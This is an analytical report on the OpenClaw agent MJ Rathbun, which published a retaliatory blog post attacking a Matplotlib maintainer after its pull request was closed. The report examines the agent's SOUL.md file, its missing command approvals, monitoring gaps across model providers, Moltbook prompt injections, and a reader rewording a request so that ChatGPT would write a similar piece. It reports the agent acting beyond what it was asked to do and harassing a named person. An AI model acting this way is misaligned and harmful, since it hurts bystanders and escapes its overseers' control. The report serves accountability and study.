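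OpenClaw spread very quickly in January 2026. On February 10, the day MJ Rathbun opened its pull request, Semgrep's *OpenClaw Security Engineer's Cheat Sheet* (2026) reported that the project had about 160,000 stars on GitHub and warned companies that somebody on their staff had probably installed it already. Five days later, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that Steinberger was joining OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open source, with the company's support.

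### How an instance works

Anyone can install OpenClaw on their own computer, and each installation runs separately. Its central program, the Gateway, runs continuously and connects the owner's messaging apps, the agent's tools and an outside language model, according to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*. The owner messages the agent on WhatsApp or Telegram, much as they would a colleague. OpenClaw has no language model of its own, but works with both models hosted on a company's servers and local ones that run on the owner's machine.

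The agent's character and memory are in ordinary text files. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* lists seven, covering the agent's operating rules, identity, soul, tools, user, long-term memory and "heartbeat". OpenClaw inserts files like these into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any conversation, so in practice their current contents define the agent.

The heartbeat is a timer. Every 30 minutes by default, the agent reads a checklist and decides whether anything on it needs doing. Owners can also set up cron jobs, which run at fixed times, and messages or other outside events can wake the agent.

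Its most powerful tool is the ability to run shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. This lets an agent use the command-line programs that many services have, such as GitHub's gh.

### SOUL.md

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends using SOUL.md for tone, opinions, humour, boundaries and bluntness, and putting operating rules in a separate file, AGENTS.md. The guide compares SOUL.md to the high-priority instructions that OpenAI recommends for setting a model's general behaviour, so a line in it should carry more weight than a remark in the middle of a conversation. The model usually follows the file, but the file is only text and cannot block a command.

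In late November 2026, OpenClaw's default *SOUL.md template* began "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It then listed five "core truths": the agent should help without filler phrases, have opinions, look for answers before asking questions, earn trust through competence, and remember that it is a guest with access to somebody's messages, files and perhaps home. A few boundaries covered privacy and group chats. The agent was also supposed to be concise, and neither "a corporate drone" nor "a sycophant".

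The default text ends with a statement that the model wakes up "fresh" each session and that these files are its memory. It also includes the line "This file is yours to evolve" and an instruction to tell the user about any change. OpenClaw reloads the file at each session, so an edit affects every later session. An agent could therefore become very different from what its owner originally wrote if the owner ignored the notices or the agent failed to send them.

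An older copy of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, still online in July 2026, includes instructions to be careful with emails, tweets and "anything public", and to "ask before acting externally" when in doubt. The February default may have been worded differently. The file that the operator later published for MJ Rathbun contains no such instructions.

OpenClaw also offers a prompt for owners who find their agent bland. Given this prompt, the agent rewrites its own SOUL.md to include strong opinions and permission to swear, and to remove any rule that could appear in an employee handbook. Several lines in MJ Rathbun's file match the prompt almost word for word, though OpenClaw may have published it later. OpenClaw's guide gives "maintain professionalism at all times" as an example of a bad rule, and the operator's only correction after the attack was to tell the agent to act more professional.

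### From a GitHub comment to a web page

The operator described the set-up in a statement on The Shamblog. The operator told the agent to create and manage its own cron reminders for almost everything. These reminders prompted it to use gh to check mentions, find projects, copy and change their code, open pull requests and respond to issues. The operator also had it build a website with Quarto, a program that turns text files into web pages, and blog there frequently, because the operator found reading a blog easier than getting messages.

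The table below reconstructs how this set-up would have led from Shambaugh's comment to the February 11 post. Only the actions on GitHub left a public record, so the order of the internal steps is inferred from the operator's statement and OpenClaw's design.

| Step | What happens | Where a person could have intervened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wake-up | A cron job starts a session. OpenClaw sends the model its files and a reminder to check GitHub. | No need, since nothing public has happened. |
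| 2. Reading | The model calls gh to list mentions, and Shambaugh's closing comment comes back as text. | The agent could report the closure and wait for an answer. |
| 3. Research | The model calls gh again for Shambaugh's profile, issues and pull requests. | The operator could ask why a coding agent needs them. |
| 4. Writing | The model writes the post, and OpenClaw saves it in the website's folder. | The operator could read the draft. |
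| 5. Publishing | The agent sends the file to its repository on GitHub, and the page goes online. | OpenClaw could hold the command until the operator approves it. |
| 6. Linking | The model calls gh to post a comment with the link under the closed pull request. | OpenClaw could hold this command too. |

Step 2 had an informal check, because the agent sometimes reported comments to its operator. The operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me", and an agent that keeps notes has good reason to stop asking after enough replies like that.

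A check at step 5 would have been more reliable, since OpenClaw itself would have enforced it. The feature existed before the incident. A January 22 copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) compares it to "a safety interlock" and describes a list of permitted commands, with optional approval by the user. By April, *Exec approvals* described running commands without approval as "now the default", which suggests that the February default may have been stricter. The operator's statement doesn't mention this setting, but by the operator's account nobody reviewed the post before it appeared, so either approval prompts were off or the agent already had permission for the commands it used.

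An operator could easily have given general permission by accident. In the April example, an entry on the list of permitted commands gives only a program's location and doesn't limit what the program may do. An operator who approved gh this way so that the agent could read its mentions would also have approved posting comments, because gh does both.

GitHub also let the agent add posts to its own repository without anyone's approval, although Matplotlib required two approvals for the agent's code. The operator could have set GitHub to require a second person's approval for changes to the website. That would have taken a few minutes to set up and a glance at each new post, but the operator wanted an agent that needed very little attention.

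### Who could see the agent, and who could stop it

MJ Rathbun had its own accounts and ran on a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer closed off from the operator's own files. This sensible practice protected the operator's personal data, but it did not protect anyone else, because the agent still had full use of its GitHub account and website. The agent's separate accounts also gave outsiders little to connect it with a person.

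The operator switched between models from several companies, so that, as The Shamblog puts it, no one company had the full picture. When OpenClaw calls a hosted model, the text goes only to the company that runs that model. One company might see the agent fixing a bug, and another might see it writing a blog post the next day. A company that looks for misuse by watching an account's behaviour over time sees only the part that passes through its own servers.

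This explanation fits the agent's general conduct better than the attack. A model needs the relevant text in its input to write about somebody, so the company whose model wrote the post probably received Shambaugh's comment, the research on him and the finished draft within a short time. A monitoring system could have detected that, but it would have had to classify an angry blog post about a named person as a problem, which is difficult when people legitimately use the same models to write criticism every day.

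Stopping the agent was harder still. Steinberger publishes OpenClaw's code but does not run other people's installations. A model company could have closed the operator's account, but the operator could have switched to another company or a local model. GitHub could have suspended crabby-rathbun, which would have ended the pull requests and taken the blog offline, but the program would have kept running and could have opened an account elsewhere. Only the operator, or the company renting out the virtual machine if there was one, could shut the agent down completely. The operator kept it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh, who did not know the operator's identity, asked them to shut it down, and the account was inactive by the time he published his fourth post.

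### Moltbook

Moltbook is laid out like Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post there. It opened on January 27 or 28, 2026; *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University, gives both dates. Owners connected their OpenClaw agents by giving them a file from the site, which contained suggested topics and instructions to visit at intervals of four hours or more. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They debated whether they were conscious and founded a religion about lobsters, and screenshots of their posts spread worldwide.

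MJ Rathbun's GitHub account dates from about January 31, when this excitement was at its height. The operator told Shambaugh that the agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on. What it read there could have influenced what it wrote in its own files. Some of the material was hostile, and Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory finding that 2.6 percent of the content contained prompt injections, passages written to make a model treat them as instructions. There is no evidence that any of these reached MJ Rathbun, and an agent did not need Moltbook to contribute code or publish a blog.

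Researchers at the security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone, with no password. It exposed about 1.5 million API keys, the secret codes agents used to identify themselves to the site. The news site 404 Media found that a person could use the open database to post as any agent. The same data showed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Many of those agents seem to have done nothing. In the October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, Garcia (2026) counted about 185,000 active agents, which had written over 4 million posts.

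Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February and cancelled every key, so no agent could post again until its owner reconnected it. OpenClaw lacks this kind of central control, and Moltbook's covered only what agents did on the site and did not stop them from running elsewhere. Meta later bought Moltbook.

### What the Tsinghua study measured

Shambaugh cited Li's study when he considered whether a person had written the attack while pretending to be an AI agent. He said it estimated that 54 percent of Moltbook activity came from humans masquerading as bots, and noted that this might include people who had prompted their agents. The study does not support the claim that these were humans masquerading as bots, because Li measured how regularly accounts posted.

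The method relies on the heartbeat. An agent that checks Moltbook on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while a person can tell it to post at any moment. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the times between posts by the average time, so a lower result means steadier posting. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced.

| Version of the study | Accounts classified | Autonomous | Unclear | Human-influenced |
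|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | 7,807 with at least three posts | 26.5% | 36.7% | 36.8% |
| February 12 | 9,838 with at least five posts | 15.3% | 29.9% | 54.8% |

The 54 percent is therefore a share of only those accounts that had posted five times or more, which were 18 percent of the total. The human-influenced share of posts is probably lower, because the accounts classed as autonomous posted about twice as often. "Human-influenced" also covers an owner sending an agent a one-line request, which is quite different from typing the post. The estimate rose by 18 percentage points in five days, as Li extended the period from ten days to fourteen and changed which accounts and timestamps to count.

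The outage may also have raised the share of accounts classified as human-influenced. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two weeks, apart from one 44-hour gap, would have an average interval of 4.54 hours and a standard deviation of 4.62. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives 1.02, so the agent would be classified as human-influenced despite its regular schedule, unless the calculation excludes the gap. When Li looked at periods of about three days after the restart, between 39 and 48 percent of accounts were classified as autonomous, about three times the share for the full fortnight.

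Li treats the outage as the main confirmation of the method. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall, and Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first. But the 36.9 percent is close to the figure in the earlier version, and the contrast is much smaller against the later 54.8 percent. Elsewhere in the study, Li explains the high share of regular accounts after the restart by saying that timer-driven agents came back before their human operators did. These two explanations conflict, and every agent needed a person to reconnect it.

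Li acknowledges being unable to test the labels against accounts whose true operation was known. The study still gives good reason to doubt Moltbook's most famous episodes, since none of the six that Li traced began with an account that posted at clearly regular intervals. It is of little help with MJ Rathbun, which worked on GitHub and had its own schedule. An agent reacting by itself to a closed pull request would also post at an irregular time.

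### OpenClaw since February

OpenClaw has kept growing. It had about 388,000 GitHub stars by late August 2026 and was still adding features in October (OpenClaw, *v2026.10.1*, 2026). Its maintainers have also had trouble with agents. One told GitHub that some contributors were running "automated software factories" that had each opened several hundred pull requests.

Much of the work has gone into security. In late January, researchers found that a malicious website could take over an owner's OpenClaw after a single click, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. OpenClaw fixed that flaw before it became public. On OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger counted 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30, and said the project had published 535 as advisories and dismissed 746 as invalid. The security firm Trail of Bits later confirmed 24 flaws, two of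 them serious, and OpenClaw fixed those that needed action, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026).

OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, blocks network installations that would leave it open to strangers, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. It also hides passwords and keys from the model, according to TechSpot, and cancels one-time approvals if an automated task starts behaving differently.

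Steinberger designed OpenClaw for "one trusted person per agent", and most of these measures protect that person from outsiders who gain access. In the MJ Rathbun case, nobody had broken in, and the person who needed protection was a stranger on another project.

The changes to command approvals are more relevant. By late November 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* listed five modes, from blocking every command to running everything without asking. In the "auto" mode, a reviewer checks commands that are not on the permitted list and can allow them once, refuse them or pass them to a person. Since version 2026.8.1, an owner who chooses "Always allow" approves only the same command, with the same details, in the same folder. If the owner approved a gh command for reading mentions this way, the agent could no longer use that approval to post a comment.

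But an owner has to turn these protections on. On an ordinary installation, OpenClaw still runs commands without asking, and sandboxing is off. Steinberger told GitHub that it is hard to balance convenience against a safe default, and users complained when the project tightened its restrictions.

The default SOUL.md has also changed and now includes the instruction "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." That might stop an agent from starting a blog on its own initiative. It would have helped less with MJ Rathbun, whose operator had asked it to blog frequently.

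## What had the operator told the agent to do?

The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about the work. The operator published these instructions about six days after the attack, in an anonymous statement on the agent's website and an accompanying copy of SOUL.md. None of the published instructions call for an attack on anyone. The Shamblog reproduces the whole file and long passages of the statement.

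### A "social experiment"

The operator described the project as "a kind of social experiment". The operator had little interest in using OpenClaw to manage email and calendars, as many people did, and wanted to see whether an agent could do dull but useful work on scientific code. The agent's main instruction was to "act as an autonomous scientific coder", which meant finding bugs in science-related projects, fixing them and opening pull requests. The operator accepted that this would take up maintainers' time but thought it might be worth it, since at worst they could close the pull request and block the account. The operator did not account for what the agent might do after a maintainer closed its pull request.

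The agent's public pages support this description of its task. On its GitHub profile as of February 12, Rathbun wrote that it scoured "public scientific and engineering GitHub repositories". In *About MJ Rathbun*, it claimed "a profound expertise" in programming languages from Fortran to Python and in several methods of simulating molecules and materials. It also hoped to earn cryptocurrency to pay for its own development and computing, an aim that isn't in the operator's summary of the task.

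The About page lists optimizing code as well as fixing bugs. The Matplotlib pull request fits that page better than it fits the operator's instruction, because column_stack wasn't broken and Shambaugh had already found the faster method.

The operator said their supervision consisted of replies of five to ten words. Typical messages were "what code did you fix?", "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported comments on GitHub, the operator replied "you respond, dont ask me". With these last two replies, the operator let the agent decide how to treat other people. The operator quoted no message about what to do when a maintainer rejects a contribution.

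The operator had told the agent to "document engagement on GitHub" in its blog, so from the start it wrote regularly about its dealings with maintainers. Most of the posts were dull. In *Afternoon Ops*, also dated February 11, Rathbun (2026) described reading about comment systems for its website and finding two small tasks in materials science software. It had also tried to open an account on GitLab, a rival to GitHub, but was waiting for a preferred username, presumably from the operator. It published its attack on Shambaugh the same day without waiting for anyone.

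The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, and claimed not to know why the agent had written it. A third denial is missing a word in the text on The Shamblog, which reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The denials before and after it make it fairly clear that the operator meant "did not".

The statement also included an apology, which The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh, who had already described the harm at length, called the apology "half-hearted".

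### SOUL.md, line by line

The table compares the main lines of MJ Rathbun's file with OpenClaw's default file as of late November 2026. The February default may have differed in places, but The Decoder quoted its opening and its invitation to edit the file that month, and both were essentially the same as in the November version.

| MJ Rathbun's file | OpenClaw's default | Likely effect in a dispute |
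|---|---|---|
| "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | "You're becoming someone." | Makes a refusal look like an affront |
| "Just answer." | Help without filler phrases | Little |
| "Have strong opinions." | Have opinions | Discourages doubt |
| "Don't stand down." | None | Encourages a fight |
| "Be resourceful." | Look for answers before asking questions | Encourages research, including reading a project's rules |
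| "Brevity is mandatory." | Be concise | Should have prevented a long post |
| "Call things out." | None | Encourages accusations, though the line also calls for "Charm over cruelty" |
| "Swear when it lands." "Be funny." | None | Little |
| "Champion Free Speech." | None | Makes publishing look like a matter of principle |
| "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit." | Rules on privacy and group chats | Should have restrained the agent |
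| "Everything else is fair game." | None | Removes other limits |
| "Just be good and perfect!" | Neither "a corporate drone" nor "a sycophant" | Leaves little room for being wrong |
| "This file is yours to evolve." | The same | Lets the agent change every line above |

MJ Rathbun's file has no equivalent of two of the default file's five core truths: that the agent should earn trust through competence, and that it is a guest. Both concern the owner's messages and files, but an agent that thought of itself as a guest might have behaved better in other people's projects.

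Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was. It contains no jailbreak, which is a prompt built to get around a model's safety training, often with layers of role-play or strings of odd characters. People who want a model to misbehave usually need one. Theahura, a blogger quoted on The Shamblog, called the file "a very tame configuration" and noted that it contains no instruction to be malicious, although the lines about being a god and about free speech "may have set it off".

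"Tame" is a fair description of each line on its own. But nearly all the substantial changes from the default encourage the agent to be more certain and less deferential, so some arguments were predictable.

### From a refusal to a grievance

A model that receives SOUL.md at the start of a session produces text that suits the character described in it. After Shambaugh's closing comment, the model had to respond as a brilliant programmer whose work had just been rejected because it didn't come from a human. According to The Decoder, Shambaugh thought the agent could have taken the rejection as an attack on its identity and treated a vengeful blog post as a "resourceful, opinionated way" to respond.

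"Don't stand down" probably did the most to turn the refusal into a quarrel. In the full line, the agent is told that if it is right, it's right, and that it should not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it. The condition is sensible, but the agent had to judge whether it was right. It had some reason to think the change worked, since a benchmark showed a 36 percent saving, the tests passed, and Shambaugh had not criticised the code. But the benchmark had no bearing on the question that mattered, which was whether Matplotlib could keep a beginner's exercise for beginners.

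The same line also gives the model a standing warning about bullies, so it can easily portray a maintainer as one for closing a pull request, which is an ordinary use of a maintainer's authority. The February 11 post does this when it describes a threatened man guarding a "little fiefdom".

The instruction to "Be resourceful" also included "Check the context. Search for it", and the agent searched Shambaugh's record. "Call things out" fits its accusation of hypocrisy. The order to blog gave the agent somewhere to publish, and "respond how you want" meant it didn't need to ask first. Each step follows a plausible reading of the instructions, so the agent could have written the post without the operator mentioning Shambaugh, retaliation or reputations.

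The agent also broke several of the same rules, which weakens this explanation. It wrote about 1,100 words where brevity was "mandatory". It was instructed, in the line on resourcefulness, to read the documentation first, but it had missed the discussion explaining why the issue was for people. It also showed no charm. If the post had been short and funny, SOUL.md would have seemed to explain that just as well. One file and one attack aren't enough to separate the effect of these lines from that of the model, or of programmers' angry posts about rejected code, which the model may have learned from.

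The operator's restraints were weak. "Don't be an asshole" comes under the heading "The Only Real Rule", but it is a general standard, and a model that sees itself as the victim of discrimination can regard a public complaint as justified. The ban on leaking private information is more definite, but the GitHub material in the attack didn't break it because Shambaugh's record there was already public. The section ends by making everything else "fair game", which allowed anything the two prohibitions did not clearly cover. A rule such as "never publish anything about a named person without asking" would have been much harder to misread.

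### Who wrote the file?

There are two main accounts of where these lines came from. In one, the operator wrote the file more or less as published and then neglected the agent. In the other, the agent gradually rewrote the file, with each edit shaping the next, until the agent had a character nobody had chosen. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere between the two.

The operator leaned towards the second account and claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had entered the file or changed. The operator had connected the agent to Moltbook early on and assumed that "configuration drift" had happened there. This is possible, since an agent could pick up a slogan from other agents' posts and save it in SOUL.md. But it would have had to happen quickly, because the agent's GitHub account was ten days old when it opened the pull request, and Moltbook was offline for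 nearly two of those days.

The mistakes in "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" suggest that a person wrote those lines, because language models seldom make such mistakes unless they are copying somebody. Shambaugh also heard a "distinctly human voice" in both lines.

The punctuation is another clue, though a small one. Shambaugh noticed that the operator's statement has curly apostrophes and the agent's posts have straight ones, and took this as a sign that the operator had drafted the statement in a word processor. In the copy of SOUL.md on The Shamblog, only the apostrophes in the "Don't stand down" line are curly, so that line may have come from a different source from the text around it, perhaps a person's phone or word processor. But models can produce curly apostrophes too, and the file had passed through several hands.

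Much of the rest does look like a model's work. Most of the file addresses the agent as "you", but in two lines the agent speaks to its owner. "Call things out" continues "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so", and in the line on brevity, one sentence "is what you get". A model could easily make this switch when turning an owner's request into a rule for itself. Several lines also match OpenClaw's prompt for livening up a bland agent. If that prompt was already in circulation, the operator may have pasted it in and let the agent rewrite its own file, which would make both accounts partly true.

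The self-editing account is therefore weakest for the three lines that best explain the attack, those on being a god, not standing down and free speech, which all show signs of a human author. The agent may have saved them itself, for example by copying a remark from a chat message into the file, but the wording would still have come from a person. That person was most likely the operator, who had an obvious reason to play down any part in it.

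The agent was required to report its edits, but that rule doesn't establish who added "Don't stand down". The agent may have added the line without sending a notice, or the operator, who preferred reading the blog to getting messages, may have paid no attention to the notice.

The agent's own testimony does not establish who wrote SOUL.md. In a post called "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", the agent published more of its configuration, including a copy of the file that matches the operator's but lacks the last several lines. It wrote of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." It could not have known which was true unless its saved notes included a record. The matching copies suggest that the file was in use, although the operator could have supplied both.

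### "Act more professional"

The operator says that when the agent reported the angry reaction to its comment on the Matplotlib pull request, their only reply was "you should act more professional". The operator was sure that "the mob" expected more. The advice was poor because it didn't mention the post, which stayed up, or tell the agent not to write about other maintainers. It was also only a chat message, while "Don't stand down" was still in SOUL.md when the operator published the file days later.

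The agent's tone did soften. In *Navigating Open Source as an AI Assistant*, dated February 12, Rathbun (2026) admitted that not everyone in open source was happy to see it there. It wrote, "I've learned to sit with that," and described open source as having always been "human-first". The day before, it had drawn the lesson that it should fight back. The operator's advice or the replies on GitHub may have caused the change.

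The agent described its instructions differently in a comment on its website's GitHub page, which The Shamblog quoted before the operator came forward. The agent wrote that it had been told to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing", and that this guidance came only after the Matplotlib incident. It may have been describing later messages or loosely paraphrasing the one the operator remembered. Both versions give the same timing, which is slight evidence that the timing is right because the agent gave its version first, though the operator could have influenced what it wrote. The comment is also muddled, since the agent named "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", its own name and account, as the one who had deployed and advised it. Shambaugh advised against giving the comment much weight.

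In the comment, the agent defended the operator. It argued that a human subordinate can be corrected, retrained or dismissed, whereas an operator can do little to an agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". It added that a boss who says "don't do that again" afterwards bears less responsibility than one who "preaches restraint beforehand".

The first argument is wrong about the facts. An operator can rewrite an agent's character overnight, read every message before it goes out and switch the agent off, none of which an employer can do with an employee. Adding a note to the system prompt can also matter, since a few lines there may have helped start the dispute. The second argument is backwards, since people usually blame a boss less for misconduct if the boss had warned against it.

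### Six more days, and the shutdown

The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. During that time the agent kept submitting code and tidying up its own procedures. In *The Complexity of Community*, a post dated February 15, it set out a routine for monitoring pull requests, which included closing those more than seven days old or turning them back into drafts (Rathbun, 2026). It also listed the add-ons installed with its copy of OpenClaw, from a coding assistant to video-editing tools. None of this was sinister, but it shows that the agent still had access to GitHub and continued to manage its own work.

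Shambaugh guesses that the operator saw the story spread and was too interested in the experiment to end it. The operator's statement gives this some support: "I kind of framed this internally as a kind of social experiment ..."

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh published an appeal on The Shamblog asking everyone with an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. He was willing to hear from the owner anonymously, and suggested that the owner prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. He most wanted the history of SOUL.md, which could have shown when each line appeared. The operator published one version of the file, without its history.

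The operator shut the agent down within days of the statement, after Shambaugh had asked them to. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports an announcement on the agent's GitHub profile that it would "cease all activity indefinitely". The operator wrote to the agent that "things got messy" and that it was time to let it go. The operator also deleted the virtual machine and the rented server it ran on, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". Switching the machine off would have been enough to stop the agent. Deleting it also destroyed any earlier versions of SOUL.md and any logs of the operator's messages stored there, unless the operator had kept a copy.

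## Did the agent decide on the attack by itself?

The agent probably wrote and published the attack without an order from its operator, though no outsider has seen the messages that could confirm this. GitHub's public records make it nearly certain that software was running the MJ Rathbun account, but they don't show what the operator told it on the night of the attack.

### Three explanations

Shambaugh sets out three explanations in the last of his four posts on The Shamblog:

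- **Autonomy.** The agent wrote the attack, and the operator did not instruct, review or approve it.
- **An order.** The operator told the agent to write the attack, or saw it coming and approved it. Shambaugh calls this "semi-autonomous".
- **An impostor.** There was no agent. A person wrote the attack, or got the text from a chatbot, and posted it while posing as an AI.

Autonomy and an order are harder to tell apart than the list suggests. In his second post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh counted an instruction in SOUL.md to retaliate against people as a human prompting the attack. In the fourth, he counts a combative SOUL.md as a form of autonomy, as long as the operator did not ask for this particular post. The operator's habitual reply, "you respond, dont ask me", is also hard to classify. If the agent reported the closure and got that answer, the operator knew about the dispute and left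 the agent to deal with it. By Shambaugh's definition, the agent would still have acted autonomously, because the operator neither asked for the attack nor saw it.

Shambaugh thought the agent had probably acted by itself before he had much evidence. On February 12, he wrote on The Shamblog that "more than likely there was no human telling the AI to do this", because people tend to use OpenClaw in a hands-off way. The summary at the top of the same post leaves out "more than likely" and states that the agent acted autonomously. Others repeated this unqualified version. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Malicious AI*, reprinted the summary with the single comment "Interesting". *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI systems, cites Shambaugh for an "autonomous attack". Neither adds any evidence. Willison was more careful on the first day, calling the agent "autonomous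 enough" to answer the closure with a link to a blog post.

### The activity log

In his second post, Shambaugh asked for statistics on when the agent was active. Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet that showed how to collect them. Shambaugh used the method to gather a fuller set, which he published through The Shamblog. Each row records one public GitHub action by the account, such as a pull request, a comment or a change to a file, with the time in UTC.

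Shambaugh found that the agent had worked in one continuous block from Tuesday evening to Friday morning (UTC), "at regular intervals day and night". The block began at 21:19 UTC on Tuesday, February 10, and lasted 59 hours. The attack went online eight hours into it, at 5:21 UTC on Wednesday, shortly after midnight in New York.

| Time (UTC) | What the account did |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 21:19 | Starred five science projects within eight seconds |
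| Tuesday 23:54 | Opened the Matplotlib pull request |
| Wednesday 1:38 | Published a blog post about the pull request |
| Wednesday 5:21 | Published the attack |
| Wednesday 5:23 | Posted a comment with a faulty link to it |
| Wednesday 5:30 | Posted the corrected comment |
| Wednesday 5:38 | Published "Two Hours of War" |
| Wednesday 5:47 | Copied the code of an unrelated project to work on |
| Wednesday 7:37, 9:37, 11:37, 13:37 and 15:37 | Published a routine blog post each time |

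The last row is the clearest sign of a machine. The account published five posts exactly two hours apart, four of them within two seconds of the same point in the hour, which is the timing of a cron job rather than a person. "Two Hours of War" fits the same schedule, which may explain its title. Rathbun wrote that the whole dispute took place "in the last two hours", although it had opened the pull request nearly six hours earlier. A model that receives a reminder to report on the last two hours could easily make that mistake.

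The attack does not fit the two-hour schedule, but neither does most of the agent's coding work, so its timing is not evidence that a person ordered it. A separate reminder to check GitHub could have triggered the attack.

The account's public activity was not fully continuous. It stopped between 1:38 and 5:21, the longest gap in the first twenty hours, and resumed with the attack. Reading, searching and drafting leave no public trace on GitHub, so the agent could have been working throughout, but a person could also have been talking to it. The account had also been silent for almost 22 hours before Tuesday evening, so somebody may have restarted the agent or changed its settings then. One of the scenarios Shambaugh considers on The Shamblog is that someone began the session by instructing the agent to hit back at anyone who tried to stop it.

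He also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have shown when the operator slept. It didn't, because the agent was often responding to other people and the plot mostly reflected the habits of American users.

### Why the log cannot rule out an order

A person posing as the agent would have had to stay awake for 59 hours, share the work with others, or set up software to handle the routine tasks, and that software would itself have been an agent. An operator with a real agent could have requested the attack in a few seconds by typing "write a blog post about this guy".

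Shambaugh accepts this. He told Weiss that the attack took up one or two of the 59 hours, and that somebody could have steered the agent for part of the time but clearly not for all of it. The remaining hours show that an agent existed, but give almost no information about who started the attack.

This can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose someone initially considers the three explanations equally likely. Suppose also that a running agent has a 90 percent chance of producing a log like this one, whether or not its operator once gave it an order, and that an impostor has a 5 percent chance. The last column shows each starting probability multiplied by the matching chance, with the results scaled to add up to 100 percent.

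| Explanation | Before the log | Chance of such a log | After the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 33.3% | 90% | 48.6% |
| An order | 33.3% | 90% | 48.6% |
| An impostor | 33.3% | 5% | 2.7% |

The log makes it very unlikely that a person posing as the agent was responsible, but it remains equally likely that the agent acted on its own or that its operator ordered the attack. Different starting probabilities would change the percentages, but the log would still not change the ratio between those last two explanations. Shambaugh calls the log "good evidence" of an agent acting autonomously, which is therefore right only in the loose sense that the agent worked without step-by-step help. In the same post, he says it is still unclear whether the operator directed the attack.

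The account's earlier history also makes an impostor less likely. It had opened eight pull requests in five other projects since February 2, and its website dates from February 8. Someone faking an AI agent to attack Shambaugh would have had to start more than a week before he closed the account's pull request. This evidence is weaker than the timing, because a hoaxer who wanted a fake agent for some other purpose could have built the same history.

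### Speed and writing style

On The Shamblog, Shambaugh argues that the research and two long, consecutive posts came too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand. This is more convincing for the second post than for the first. The first post, the attack, followed nearly four hours of public silence, and an angry person can write 1,100 words in less time than that. But the second, "Two Hours of War", mentions the corrected link, which went up less than eight minutes before the post. A person could have drafted most of it beforehand, but a chatbot could have written all of it in seconds. The speed is therefore evidence that a person didn't type the text, but a person could still have asked a chatbot to write it.

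The technical mishaps that Rathbun listed in "Two Hours of War" are better evidence that an agent did the work. The activity log confirms two of them. The second copy of the attack came about two minutes after the first, and the corrected comment came seven minutes after the faulty one. A hoaxer could have staged these dull errors, but it's hard to see why. The post mentions no order from the operator, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because the post has no heading for instructions received.

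Shambaugh also points to the style of the agent's posts, which have dashes, bold type, lists, short lead-in questions and the same weighty tone throughout. The operator's statement wanders and has spelling errors and curly apostrophes, unlike the agent's posts. These differences distinguish a model's text from a person's typing, but they don't show whether the agent chose to write the attack or was ordered to, since the same model would have produced the words either way. An impostor could also have copied the text from a chatbot.

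One reader of The Shamblog, Velveteen, tested how easily a person could get a text like the agent's. Shambaugh had written that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse such a request on their own websites. Velveteen worded a request to ChatGPT to hide the aim of producing a hit piece, and received an essay titled "Prejudice Against AI Is Not Quality Control — It's Insecurity Masquerading as Policy". The essay criticized an unnamed reviewer's policy as gatekeeping and fear of competition, much as the agent had criticized Shambaugh. Another reader, Itsa me, objected that Shambaugh meant safeguards against combing through a named person's history, which Velveteen's request did not involve.

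The objection is fair, but the test still shows that an operator could have got the tone of the attack with one innocent-sounding sentence. It also removes a reason for suspecting that the operator ordered the attack, which is that the accusation of insecurity looks like a personal grudge. ChatGPT made the same accusation about nobody in particular, so the agent did not need a resentful operator to make it.

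### The apology, the delay and the coin

The apology is weak evidence of whether the agent acted on its own, because an operator who ordered the attack could also have ordered the apology. Shambaugh also argues that there was little reason to expect the post to go viral, which makes a publicity stunt less likely. Sid Bloom, another reader of The Shamblog, thought publicity was the wrong motive to consider, because some people harass strangers just for a laugh.

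The operator's behaviour afterwards is just as hard to interpret. The Shamblog lists the six days before the operator came forward as evidence that they ordered the attack, since someone who regretted an accident might have spoken up sooner. It lists their coming forward at all as evidence that the agent acted on its own. Both inferences are reasonable, but they largely cancel out. Even an innocent operator had good reason to hesitate once thousands of strangers were angry, and it made sense for a guilty one to offer an innocent explanation before anyone identified them.

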